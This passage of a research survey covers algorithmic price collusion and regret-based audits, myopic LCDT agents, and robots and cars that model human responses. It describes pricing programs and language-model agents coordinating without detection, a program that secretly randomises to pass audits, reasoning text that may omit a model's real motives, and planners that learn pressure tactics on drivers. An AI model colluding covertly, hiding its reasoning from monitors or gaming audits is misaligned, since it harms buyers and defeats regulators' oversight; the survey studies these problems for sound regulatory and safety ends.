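A seller at the cartel price could have earned 40.5 instead of 36, so it would fail any reasonable audit. The third row shows the seller that anticipates how its rival's follower software will respond. Its regret is less than half of 1 per cent of its profit, and the follower has no regret. An audit that tolerated a regret of 0.5 would pass this seller, as well as two sellers that both charge 4.5.

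The follower has a perfect record because it plays a best response to the price it sees, even though its speed is the reason both prices are above 4. Hartline accepts this result. On that view, the follower is behaving competitively and the leader is not, whether or not anyone would call the leader's behaviour collusion. Hartline adds that nobody can distinguish such a leader from an ignorant seller that happens to charge too much. If one seller charges 4.29 because it expects the software to follow, and another because it has misjudged demand, their records are identical, and the audit cannot show why each chose that price.

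The audit uses ordinary regret rather than *policy regret*, which compares a seller's earnings with what it would have earned at a different price if its rivals had responded to the change. Against the follower software, a seller charging 4 has no ordinary regret but a policy regret of 0.14, the extra profit it would have earned by moving to 4.29. The seller charging 4.29 has no policy regret. Programs that minimise policy regret therefore learn to take rivals' responses into account, which is why Hartline, Long and Zhang regard them as a problem.

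### Calibrated regret

Real sellers change their prices, so the audit needs a way to judge a whole sequence. The simplest method compares the seller's earnings with those from the best single price. Hartline, Long and Zhang use a stricter measure, *calibrated regret*, which allows a different replacement for each price the seller used. Over T rounds, it is

R = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)],

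where pₜ is the price in round t, uₜ gives the profit from any price in that round with the rivals' prices unchanged, and σ is a rule such as "wherever you charged 6, charge 5 instead".

Their example shows why the stricter measure is necessary. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and buyers value each product at random amounts between 0 and 1. Seller 1 can tell when a buyer values neither product above 0.5. It charges those buyers 0.3 and everyone else 0.66, while seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 could not have earned more by charging everyone the same price, because it would have lost the benefit of telling buyers apart. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66, and only calibrated regret measures that missed gain.

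Hartline, Wang and Zhang later showed that the weaker measure can fail even when nobody has private information. One seller can lead a common type of learning program into many rounds of high prices, and both sellers earn more than they would at any competitive outcome. Neither would have earned more by charging one fixed price throughout. At least one seller in such a pair would fail a test based on calibrated regret.

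If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks to zero, their prices approach a *correlated equilibrium*, where prices may move together but each seller's price is the best response given what the seller can infer from it about the others' prices. In the two-seller example, the only such equilibrium is for both to charge 4. The audit has to allow prices to move together because sellers in real markets may all know, for example, that hotel rooms are in greater demand on weekdays.

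### Estimating sales that never happened

To calculate regret, an auditor needs to know what the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. The method in both papers relies on programs that choose prices partly at random and record the probabilities. Suppose a program has a 1 in 20 chance of charging 5 in each round. If it charges 5 and the seller sells 6 units, the auditor records 6 × 20 = 120 units for that price. If it charges another price, the auditor records zero units for 5. The average over many rounds is close to what the seller would have sold per round at a price of 5.

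The 2024 audit required programs to give every possible price some chance of being chosen. The 2025 version lets a seller avoid some prices, but the auditor assumes that each avoided price would have sold as many units as possible. Because demand never rises with price, that maximum is the number of units sold at the nearest lower price the seller does try.

Sellers can fail this audit because they don't experiment. Suppose a seller in the running example charges 4 in every round against a rival that also charges 4. Its true regret is zero, but the auditor can't rule out that it would have sold the same 8 units at a price of 5, for a profit of 40 instead of 32, so the seller fails. Hartline, Wang and Zhang intend this result because they think the seller should have to show that it is competitive.

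The audit also needs a great deal of data. If r is the regret that the regulator tolerates, α the acceptable chance of error, k the number of possible prices, p̄ the highest of them, and π the smallest probability that the program gives to any price it uses, then a sufficient number of rounds is

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kp̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)².

Here sales in a round lie between 0 and 1. With ten prices up to 1, a tolerance of 0.01, a smallest probability of 2 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance of error, T is about 43 billion. With a tolerance of 0.05, T is still 1.7 billion. A program that gave each of the ten prices at least a 2 per cent probability would also have to choose prices at random in a fifth of its rounds.

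The formula gives a number that is certain to be enough, but a smaller one might be enough in a real audit. Hartline and colleagues say that for now the method suits online markets with very frequent transactions. It would not be useful for auditing a petrol station that changes its price once a day.

### When the regulator doesn't know costs

A high price can be competitive if the seller's costs are high. The auditor therefore calculates the seller's regret at every cost the regulator considers plausible and uses the lowest value. If a seller and its rival both charge 6, the outcome of the seller's audit depends on which costs the regulator considers plausible.

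| Cost that the auditor assumes | Best response to 6 | Regret at a price of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the true cost) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |

If the regulator thinks costs could be as high as 3, both sellers can charge the cartel price and pass.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang found that this can happen without anyone lying about costs. They simulated two Q-learning sellers with true costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The programs mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. If the tolerance were 0.006, that seller would fail the check if the regulator knew its cost but pass if the regulator allowed for costs up to 0.3.

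They suggest that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in each market, and that outside suppliers of pricing software record the costs their clients enter. This brings back some of the work the audit was supposed to avoid, but it is still easier than reconstructing demand, costs and motives after the fact, as a court would have to do under Kaplow's proposal.

### What a pass guarantees

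With enough data, a seller whose regret is at most r will pass the audit with probability at least 1 − α, and a seller whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost will fail with the same probability. Between these levels, a seller may pass or fail. In the running example, with known costs and a tolerance of 0.5, two sellers charging the same price are guaranteed to pass with probability 1 − α only at prices up to about 4.67, and to fail with that probability only at prices above about 4.94.

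The result also applies only to the run that produced the data. Suppose a program secretly flips a coin before it starts, then colludes on heads and competes on tails. If it gets tails, it passes. Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove that no test of the data from that run can reliably estimate the program's regret across both possibilities. They accept this, and would not penalise the seller even if the auditor knew about the coin. This is sensible for a regulator concerned with prices, provided the audit continues while the program runs. It does not help someone who wants to know before deployment whether an agent ignores responses.

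### Bids that move together

The regret audit examines one seller at a time. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for bidders to profit together without changing any one bidder's record. The bidders need not anticipate each other's responses, so the scheme mainly challenges the idea that a clean record means a competitive market.

Suppose two bidders each bid a random amount between 0 and 1 in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. The seller receives 2/3 on average if the bids are independent, but only 1/2 if they are always identical. Each bidder's own bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both cases.

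In the general construction, each bid consists of a part that an auditor can predict from public information and a part that looks random. Colluding bidders share a secret key, which lets each of them compute the same unpredictable number z from public data about the auction, without exchanging messages. Each then combines it with a private random number e:

√ρ × z + √(1 − ρ) × e.

If z and e are both standard normal, so is the result, for any ρ between 0 and 1. Each bidder converts this number into the random part of its usual bid. The random parts are independent when ρ is 0 and move together perfectly when ρ is 1.

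A test that compares one bidder's bids with a competitive benchmark cannot detect this collusion. Xu and colleagues prove that if such a test wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest bidders, it will also flag 5 per cent of colluding ones, however much data it has. The proof requires a fresh value of z in every auction. If z tends to stay high or low for several auctions in a row, so do each bidder's bids, and an auditor can notice the pattern.

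The case against regret audits is less certain. Colluding bidders have some regret, because each could earn more by responding differently to the shared number. But honest bidders who make random errors also have regret, and in the simulations they had more. An audit lenient enough to pass them would therefore pass the colluding bidders. Xu and colleagues checked this in a range of settings but have not proved it in general. The argument also assumes that the random part of an honest bid is error rather than a good response to something the auditor can't see.

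The researchers then looked for the same effect in language models, with no secret key. They gave 20 models from 19 developers three different prompts each and had the 60 agents bid for simulated orders. After removing the part of each bid that they could predict from the order's features, they measured the remaining correlation between agents' bids. At a low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, the average correlation was 0.053 between agents using the same model and 0.0001 between agents using different models. The same-model correlation fell as the temperature rose and disappeared by 1.0.

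Two companies that use the same model may coordinate without knowing it. The effect is small, though, and for some models it was absent or negative. The simulations in which colluding bidders profited used a correlation of 0.9. Many of the models tested were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

Comparing bidders with each other quickly exposes the scheme in simulations, but this is harder in a real market. Xu and colleagues studied 77,684 bids from auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Many pairs of bidders had bids that moved together for lawful reasons, often because one company was bidding under several names. Even after the researchers removed the pairs they could identify as belonging together, a test needed a correlation threshold of at least 0.50 to flag only 5 per cent of the rest. More data did not lower this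 threshold. The researchers suggest that regulators should instead count a market's independent decision-makers. On one day, 23 separate operators were behind 40 bidding identities.

### Useful information without collusion

Some regulators and legislators would prefer to stop pricing programs from exchanging any information, even indirectly through their prices. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue that such a ban would also prohibit the learning that leads to competitive prices.

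If a program earns more than it could have with any single fixed choice, its changing choices reveal valuable information. Suppose a program chooses among three actions for 100 rounds, and conditions change without warning halfway through.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first 50 rounds | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Each of the last 50 rounds | −1 | 1 | 0 |

To be sure of having no calibrated regret, the program must choose action 1 for the first 50 rounds, because conditions might never change. This earns it 25. After the change, it can choose action 1 for at most 25 more rounds, because beyond that it would have done better to replace action 1 with action 3 throughout. It must then choose action 2 for the remaining rounds. It finishes with at least 25, but no single action would have earned more than 0.

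In the paper's main theorem, conditions change because another learning program adjusts gradually, as many standard ones do. The theorem shows that in some games, programs without calibrated regret never permanently stop revealing valuable information through their behaviour. An examiner therefore can't treat useful patterns in two programs' prices as proof of collusion.

Hartline and colleagues conclude that regulators should distinguish between information that programs need to choose well and information that predictably helps them keep prices high. They suggest statistical tests on data from real use, legal protection for programs that pass, and closer scrutiny of shared vendors and of services that pool competitors' confidential data.

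The theorem concerns specially constructed games, which the researchers admit may not be representative. It does count against a complete ban on indirect information exchange. But the researchers also criticise California's AB 325, which does not prevent a company from running its own learning program. The objection would not apply to a rule against anticipating responses either, because such a rule lets a program learn from its rivals' prices and restricts only what the program assumes about the effects of its own.

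### Reading a language model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which provides another source of evidence. If a pricing agent writes "they will match me if I cut to 4.5" and then charges 6, that is good evidence that it anticipated a response. But the sentence may not have influenced the price. A stronger test is to change the text and see whether the price changes. When Fish and colleagues rewrote their agents' notes, prices changed slightly.

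If the agent writes nothing about its rival's response, that is much weaker evidence that it ignored the response. A model may reach its answer without writing out every step, and what it writes may omit the real reason for its choice. If a developer penalised a model for mentioning rivals' responses, the model might learn to stop mentioning them but still charge the same price.

An examiner with access to the model's internals could use a *probe*, a small program trained to read a particular piece of information from the numbers the model computes. For example, the examiner could record these numbers in the two simulations, one with a fixed rival and one with a matching rival, and train a probe to tell which rival the model faces. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the model contains information about how its rival will respond.

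Finding the rival's response represented inside the model would not show that the model had broken the rule, because an agent may know how its rival will respond and, like an LCDT agent, not use this knowledge when it chooses. The examiner would have to change the numbers that represent the rival's response, leave the model's forecast unchanged, and see whether the price changes. Even if the price stays the same, the model may still hold the information in another form that the probe missed.

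## If agents ignore one another, does the harm stop?

Even if a regulator could confirm that every pricing program ignores its rivals' responses, buyers might not pay less. The best reason to expect lower prices comes from simulations in which programs kept prices high by punishing each other's price cuts. But later work has also found high prices among programs that never punish rivals, including some that have no information about them.

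### Programs that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had Q-learning programs compete in essentially the same market that Fish and colleagues later used with language models. Each program chose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the price that maximizes joint profit. Its input was the two sellers' prices from the previous period, which makes 225 possible situations, and it kept an estimate of the long-run value of each price in each situation.

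After every period, the program revised its estimate for the price it had just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + γ × best estimate in the new situation).

Conjeaud and colleagues ran programs of this kind with a learning rate α of 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.95. The learning rate sets how quickly new results replace old ones. The programs began by choosing prices at random and experimented less over time.

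Calvano's programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the other cut its own for a while in response, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The result held when the researchers changed the number of sellers, gave them different costs or demand, or added uncertainty.

The formula explains how a program can learn to avoid punishment without any concept of it. A price cut raises this period's profit, but the rival then charges less, and even the best available price earns little. Shortening programs' horizons therefore seemed promising. So did withholding rivals' prices, as some of the proposed rules on software inputs would do, so that programs could not single out a price cut for punishment.

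### Leaving the rival out

Many companies set prices with a method simpler than Q-learning, which Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) describe in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*. A program fits a demand curve to its own past prices and sales, charges the price that the curve predicts will be most profitable, and repeats this as new data arrive. The curve often has no term for competitors' prices, because the firm can't observe them in real time or prefers a simpler model. A program without this term cannot anticipate a rival's response, because it has no representation of a rival.

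In the two-seller example, what this program learns depends on what the rival happened to be charging when the data came in.

| Seller 1's price | Units sold if the rival charged the same | Units sold if the rival stayed at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 5.5 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 |

If the two prices moved together in the past, seller 1 appears to lose only one customer for each unit it adds to its price. The program then fits the curve 12 − p and charges 6, like the earlier program whose rival matched every price within minutes. But here this can happen even if neither seller responds to the other. If the rival's price stayed at 5, the program correctly estimates a loss of two customers per unit, fits 17 − 2p, and charges 4.25, which is its best response to 5. It would also estimate the slope correctly if the rival's price had varied independently of its own, and the rival's average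 price would become part of the constant.

The mistake can sustain itself. Suppose both programs have data from only the first two rows, where their prices moved together. Each now charges 6 and sells 6 units, exactly as its curve predicted. Neither will ever get data showing that it could earn 40.5 by cutting its price to 4.5 while the other still charges 6.

Partial correlation has a partial effect. Let r now be the slope of a line fitted to the rival's past prices as a function of the seller's own. The program will then estimate that each unit of price costs it 2 − r customers. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, give the general equations, and in this market two such sellers with the same average price can settle only at

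p = 12/(3 − r).

This is the same formula as for sellers with a conjectured response of r. A correlation in old data therefore raises the price by the same amount as a belief that the rival will follow, even though these sellers have no beliefs about rivals.

### Where the correlation comes from

Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, studied two sellers of this kind and found that their prices could end up below, at or above the competitive level, depending on how the sellers started. According to Baek and colleagues, the proof constructs a three-period history for each final price, after which neither program changes its price again. This shows which prices can last but not which ones are likely.

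Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) found a case in which the correlation is perfect. They studied identical programs that try different prices and favour those with high average profits or few trials so far. The programs contained no randomness, and Baek and colleagues explain that when demand was not random either, two copies were choosing the same price by the third round. In the two-seller example, two such programs choosing among prices of 4, 5 and 6 would earn profits of 32, 35 and 36, and settle on 6. Neither would ever get data on what happens when only one of them cuts its price.

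Companies rarely run identical programs in identical conditions, so Baek and colleagues studied sellers that start independently. In their model, each seller first tries random prices around some average, chosen independently of the other's, and then switches to fitting demand curves. Their main numerical example is equivalent to the two-seller market with every price divided by six, so the results are easy to convert.

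Suppose both sellers start by trying prices close to 3. The two prices vary independently, so each program learns the true slope and moves to its best response, 3.75. But both programs have now raised their prices together. As this shared rise comes to dominate the data, each program's records show 9 units sold at 3 and 8.25 at 3.75, so sales seem to fall by only one unit when the price rises by 1. Both programs raise their prices again, and if the initial experiments were small and the programs run for long enough, they end up at 6.

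If the sellers start with prices around 5, both first cut them towards 4.25. Because the prices fall together, they become correlated, which pushes the sellers' estimates back up, and prices settle at 5, where r has reached 0.6. Sellers that start out charging too little can therefore end up with higher prices than sellers that start out charging too much.

Chance also affects the outcome when data are limited. In simulations where both sellers started just below the competitive benchmark, at about 3.96, prices stayed near 4 in roughly a quarter of the 2,500 runs and ended near 6 in the rest. Larger initial experiments brought prices closer to 4 because they gave each program more independent variation to learn from.

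The proof covers starting points where both sellers charge more than their best response to the other's average price, or both charge less. Averages of 5 and 4.5 meet this condition, but 6 and 4.2 do not, because the first seller charges more than its best response while the second charges less than its best response of 4.5. If the sellers draw their starting averages at random from the same range around the benchmark, they have at least a 37.5 per cent chance of meeting the condition in this market, and that chance rises with the number of sellers.

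Baek and colleagues also simulated the rental market in central Boston, with the rent for each of 801 representative homes set independently. They defined current rents as competitive, which put the joint-profit rents about 25 per cent higher. For most starting points, the median rent finished above the competitive level, and in a separate test rents rose above it within five rounds. Because the simulation assumes that current rents are competitive, it can't show whether Boston's landlords already overcharge.

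In this simulation, hundreds of small sellers still misread demand because their prices moved together, even though Turner and Farrell's example suggested that anticipated responses hardly matter in a market with a hundred equal firms. Competition from many rivals may therefore offer less protection against this error than against tacit collusion.

### Programs that keep experimenting

These sellers stop experimenting after the first phase. Wu and Zeevi studied sellers that keep experimenting, in markets where demand also varies at random. They call a seller "oblivious" if it leaves rivals' prices out of its demand model and "informed" if it includes them.

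If oblivious sellers gradually stop experimenting, their average prices settle at one of many possible levels, determined by chance. In simulations where both sellers reduced their experiments on the same schedule, prices ended above the competitive level in most runs. When one seller experimented much more than the other, prices clustered around the competitive level.

If all the oblivious sellers keep running independent price experiments of a constant size, their prices converge to the competitive benchmark, apart from the experiments themselves. The proof requires the experiments to be large relative to the effect of the omitted prices, but simulated prices converged even when the experiments were too small by a factor of ten or more. This does not really conflict with Baek and colleagues, because their sellers ran out of the independent variation that continued experiments supply.

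Experiments cost money, though. In the running example, a seller that adds a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 to a price of 4 loses about 0.17 per period on average. An informed seller can gradually reduce its experiments and still learn the true demand. Wu and Zeevi therefore conclude that every owner does better by including rivals' prices, and that high prices from oblivious programs are unlikely to last.

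I find the first half of this more convincing than the second. The comparison assumes that oblivious sellers never stop experimenting. Wu and Zeevi argue that each seller wants to experiment more than the rest, because a seller whose prices vary much more than its rivals' learns its true best response while the others keep choosing badly. But two oblivious sellers that both stopped early and ended up at a price of 6 earn 36 each, while two informed sellers earn 32 each. The oblivious sellers' owners may see no reason to replace programs that appear to be working well.

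The informed sellers forecast each rival's next price from its past average, treat that forecast as fixed, and choose the best response to it. They fully ignore how rivals might respond to their own prices, and under Wu and Zeevi's conditions this brings prices down to the competitive level. The oblivious sellers don't anticipate responses either, but they can go wrong because they never separate the effect of their own price from the effect of their rivals' prices. Withholding rivals' prices from a program would make punishment harder, but it would also make this error more likely.

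### High prices without threats or mistakes

The sellers stuck at 6 are making a mistake, since either could earn more, at least for a while, by undercutting. Many economists would not call this collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) quotes Calvano's team as saying that collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments, as opposed to "a failure to optimize". The paper then shows that high prices can arise without such a scheme and without a failure to optimize.

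In their simplest market, the cheaper seller gets every customer, costs are zero, and buyers will pay up to 1, so competition should push the price close to zero. The first seller uses a no-regret learner. The second ignores the first and draws its price from the same probability distribution in every round, so it can't threaten anyone.

Suppose the second seller is equally likely to charge any price from 0 to 1. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is greatest when p is 1/2. The learner therefore settles near 1/2 and earns 1/4 per round. The second seller undercuts it half the time, at an average price of 1/4, and earns 1/8 per round. Buyers pay 3/8 on average, far above the competitive price.

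The second seller can do better by choosing its price distribution carefully. Suppose it charges p or more with probability 1/(ep), for every p from 1/e (about 0.37) up to 1, where e is about 2.718. The first seller then expects to earn 1/e at any price in that range, and a tiny adjustment to the distribution makes that seller prefer a price just below 1. The second seller usually undercuts that price and also earns about 1/e. Buyers pay about 0.74, which agrees with what Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed for markets with many possible prices.

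If the first seller's program has no calibrated regret, this pair is very nearly an equilibrium, meaning that neither owner could earn appreciably more by switching to any other program, however sophisticated.

This is a serious problem for a ban on threats, but less so for a ban on anticipating responses. The second program doesn't anticipate responses from round to round, but its owner chose its price distribution by anticipating how the learner would respond. An owner who treated the learner's price as fixed would undercut it. A ban that covered the choice of program as well as each price would therefore rule out this arrangement, if someone could enforce it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that prices become competitive when both sellers use a common kind of learner that favours whichever price would have done best against the rival's past prices.

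The ban would not apply to the seller that picks every price with equal probability, because its owner need not predict anything. But the program also isn't setting prices to increase its own profit from round to round, and it would fail a regret audit, although the learner selling alongside it would pass.

### Must the owners have coordinated?

Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite view in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*. They argue that learning programs reach very high prices only if someone chooses their settings jointly, and that the law should treat this as explicit collusion.

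The researchers simulated two owners who each choose a Q-learning program's learning rate, discount factor and rate of experimentation. Ten values for each setting gave a million possible pairs of programs, and each pair ran 40 times for 40,000 rounds. The programs chose whole-number prices from 0 to 6 and could see the rival's last price. The cheaper seller served the whole market, and the number of units it sold was 6 minus its price.

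Only one pair had settings that neither owner could gain by changing. Both programs had a learning rate of 0.12 and a discount factor of 0.22, and chose a price at random about 28 per cent of the time. Their prices fluctuated, and their profits were only slightly above the competitive level.

The low discount factor helps to explain this. Two sellers that share the market at the joint-profit price of 3 earn 4.5 each, and one that cuts its price to 2 earns 8. Even the harshest punishment, earning nothing in every later round, would deter the cut only if the discount factor were at least 3.5/8, or about 0.44. The discount factor here is 0.22, so no punishment is severe enough. Owners competing with each other would therefore choose programs for which a price war is little threat, without anyone ordering them to.

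Much of the difference from Calvano's result comes from which profits count. Carissimo and colleagues include the profits earned while the programs are learning, so any profit lost to experimenting counts against a program. Calvano's team judged programs by their profits after learning. That would be reasonable for a company that trained its program in a simulator first, but Carissimo and colleagues point out that such a program would meet rivals it had not trained against.

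The legal conclusion goes well beyond the experiment. Even if owners who tuned their programs against each other would avoid the settings that produce the highest prices, it doesn't follow that owners who have those settings must have agreed on them. Two shops might buy the same software and leave it on its default settings without ever speaking. The simulation also let owners choose only among versions of one kind of program. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues allow every possible program and find a pair that sustains high prices even though each owner's choice is very nearly the best reply to the other's. High prices therefore don't always require owners to design their programs together.

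The conflict over oblivious sellers is smaller. Wu and Zeevi agree with Carissimo and colleagues that owners who choose their programs competitively should end up with near-competitive prices. But Baek and colleagues show how firms could reach high prices with an ordinary method that each adopted for its own convenience. Carissimo and colleagues suggest that steady high prices may be evidence of collusion between the programs' designers, and a regulator who relied on that could wrongly accuse these firms of conspiring.

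### What else a rule would need

Ignoring responses removes one cause of high prices, the expectation of punishment, but it doesn't correct a program's undetected errors in estimating its demand.

A regulator who wanted lower prices would therefore also have to regulate how programs estimate demand. The programs would need either to measure the effect of rivals' prices separately from the effect of their own, or to keep experimenting independently at some cost to their owners. The first option means giving programs their rivals' past prices, the same information that Calvano's programs used to punish price cuts.

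## What does an agent lose by ignoring responses?

A seller that ignored everyone's responses would also ignore its customers' responses. In the two-seller example, a seller that raises its price by one unit loses two sales because some customers decide not to buy. If the seller followed LCDT and treated customers as agents, it would expect to sell the same number of units at any price, so it would charge as much as it could. Any usable ban therefore has to specify whose responses the agent should ignore. How much the agent loses depends on how much its task relies on those responses.

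### Requests and instructions

A request is worthwhile only if it changes what someone does. Suppose a person will open a door with probability 0.9 if a robot asks and 0.1 if it stays silent. An LCDT robot whose prior gives equal chances to asking and staying silent assumes the door will open with probability 0.5 either way. If speaking takes any effort, the robot stays silent, and its real chance of getting through is 0.1 instead of 0.9.

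An LCDT agent is also indifferent to a person's approval. This indifference matters most when approval is the agent's only reward. In a comment on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Holtman pointed out that such an agent would consider acting at random no worse than doing its job.

LCDT also cuts the links from the agent's current decision to its own later ones, which makes long projects fragile. The agent will start building a paperclip factory only if its prior assigns a high probability to continuing tomorrow. Another commenter on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* worried about the effect on reasoning, since working through a hard problem also takes many steps. An agent that expects to do nothing after the current step has no reason to gather information for the next one. If it expects to continue, it can reason at length, but it can also make the long-term plans that a myopic agent was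 supposed to avoid.

### Simulating an adviser

Shimi and Hubinger accept these losses because their agent would have the narrower job of predicting the answers of HCH, an imaginary person who consults simulated copies of themselves. The agent scores well if its output matches HCH's, whether or not anyone reacts to it. People can then read the answer and act on it.

Simulating a person recovers much of the lost ability, but it also brings back anticipated responses. A person who wanted a door opened would decide to ask, so a faithful simulation would produce the request. A simulated manager who expected the rival to match any price would recommend charging 6. LCDT only keeps the simulator from adding its own manipulation. The simulator has no reason to hide how the simulation works, even if the simulated person is deceptive.

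In a discussion of *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Holtman doubted that the answers would be reliable, because HCH could amplify small errors in the agent's model of people. Suppose each simulated person answers wrongly 2 per cent of the time, and the first consults three copies, who each consult three more. The final answer relies on 13 simulated people, and if their errors are independent, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. Collman thought this might be manageable if the model could accurately estimate how unreliable it was and report that uncertainty.

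Collman worried that the agent would misjudge any agents inside its simulation. Hubinger replied that it might be safer to simulate people without creating agents, but conceded that this might be impossible to do efficiently. Collman objected that anything that reproduces a person's choices closely enough should itself count as an agent. Collman also tentatively suggested giving LCDT agents numbered levels and letting each one consider its influence on those with higher numbers. An agent could then manage simulated helpers that follow the same rule. Nobody in the discussion showed that this would work.

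### Robots in crowds

Robotics provides better measurements, because engineers can run the same robot with and without a model of how people respond. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot problem", which occurs when a robot without such a model plans its path through a crowd. Once the crowd is complex enough, the path-planning software rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

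When people walk shoulder to shoulder down a corridor towards a robot, it can get through only if somebody steps aside. A robot that expects everyone to keep walking as before finds no way through and freezes. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) notes that even perfect knowledge of everyone's path would not prevent this freezing unless the robot also had a model of cooperation.

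In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this by having a robot travel six metres through a lunchtime crowd in a university cafeteria. They completed 488 runs with several planners and human operators, and counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of somebody and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. A planner that forecast each person's movement separately was unsafe in 63 per cent of its 126 runs, compared with 19 per cent of 108 runs for one that assumed people and the robot would avoid each other.

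The separate forecasts used data on where diners usually went, such as the pizza counter. A simpler cooperative planner had no such data but was unsafe in only 28 per cent of runs. Trautman and colleagues explain that the non-cooperative planner "believes itself invisible". It tended to creep along the walls, but the robot couldn't do this precisely enough to be safe. A cautious planner that looked only half a second ahead was always safe, but it could not get through crowds denser than about 0.55 people per square metre.

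These results don't quite measure what an agent loses by ignoring responses. The cooperative planner looked for the most probable combination of paths for everyone, including the robot, and followed the robot's path in that combination. It did not compare what people would do if the robot went left with what they would do if it went right. The robot's path is also the most probable one given the other paths in the combination, so a robot that treated those paths as fixed could choose it too. Much of the improvement may therefore come from forecasting that people will make room because they can see the robot coming, and an agent that ignores responses could also make that forecast.

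Either way, the robot depends on people to make room. *Frozone* (2020) describes a method that makes freezing less common by steering robots away from places where they are likely to freeze. Its designers acknowledge that they cannot eliminate freezing without human cooperation.

### Cars that expect others to give way

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, went further and had a car choose its actions by their expected effect on another driver. If x is the situation on the road, u the car's planned actions, and h(x, u) the driver's expected response, the car chooses u to maximise

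R(x, u, h(x, u)),

where R is the car's reward. A car that ignored responses would replace h(x, u) with a forecast that did not depend on u. The researchers estimated what human drivers want from their behaviour and assumed that the driver would respond optimally.

Sadigh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car changing lanes. The car merges behind a human driver if it treats the driver as a moving obstacle, but in front if it expects the driver to brake. The planner also used anticipated responses to work out less obvious tactics that nobody had programmed. It found a polite one, backing up slightly at a junction to get a driver to go first, and an impolite one, blocking two lanes to make a driver move to a third.

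More recent studies change only how the planner treats other drivers' responses. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) compared five planners, all built on the same prediction model, in simulated traffic where some drivers were willing to give way and others were not.

| How the planner predicts other drivers | Completed merges into the next lane | Collisions when joining from a ramp | Collisions when turning left | Deadlocks when turning left |
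|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 37.5% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Considers responses only to its previous plan | 56.25% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| Considers only the likeliest response to each plan | 62.5% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Considers several responses with fixed probabilities | 56.25% | 15% | 10% | 30% |
| Considers several responses and updates their probabilities | 75% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

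The planner that ignored responses completed half as many merges as the best planner. But on the ramp, it crashed less often than the three planners that modelled responses less well than the best planner did, because those three overestimated the chance that the approaching car would yield. Mustafa and colleagues report 20 runs per scenario, so a collision rate of 10 per cent means two crashes. The merge rates are all multiples of one sixteenth, so they seem to come from 16 runs. The study is too small to rank the planners reliably, although the difference in completed merges is large.

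In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison on larger benchmarks, which score driving from 0 to 100 for progress, safety and comfort. They ran their planner with two kinds of forecast from the same model, one that took the car's own plan into account and one that did not. On a set of scenarios chosen because an earlier planner had done badly on them, ignoring responses did not lower the score, which was 85.35 with the first kind of forecast and 85.49 with the second. On 30 scenarios that required changing lanes, ignoring responses lowered the score from 89.07 to 84.71. Neither version caused a collision in those 30 scenarios, and the score fell because the car made less progress.

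Older planners seem to lose much more by ignoring responses, but much of this apparent loss comes from having too few options. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, tested a planner that assumes every other vehicle will keep its present speed. It scored about 92 in ordinary traffic but only 42 on 80 difficult scenarios, many of them highly interactive. When they gave it more manoeuvres to choose from, including lane changes it had not previously evaluated, its score on the difficult scenarios rose to 64. The *INTERACT* planner, which does model responses, later scored 58 on the same scenarios.

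Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues also gave several planners perfect forecasts, including one planner designed to account for how traffic would respond to each of its plans. That planner's score on the difficult scenarios fell from 37 to 25, which shows that an agent can have accurate information about responses and use it poorly.

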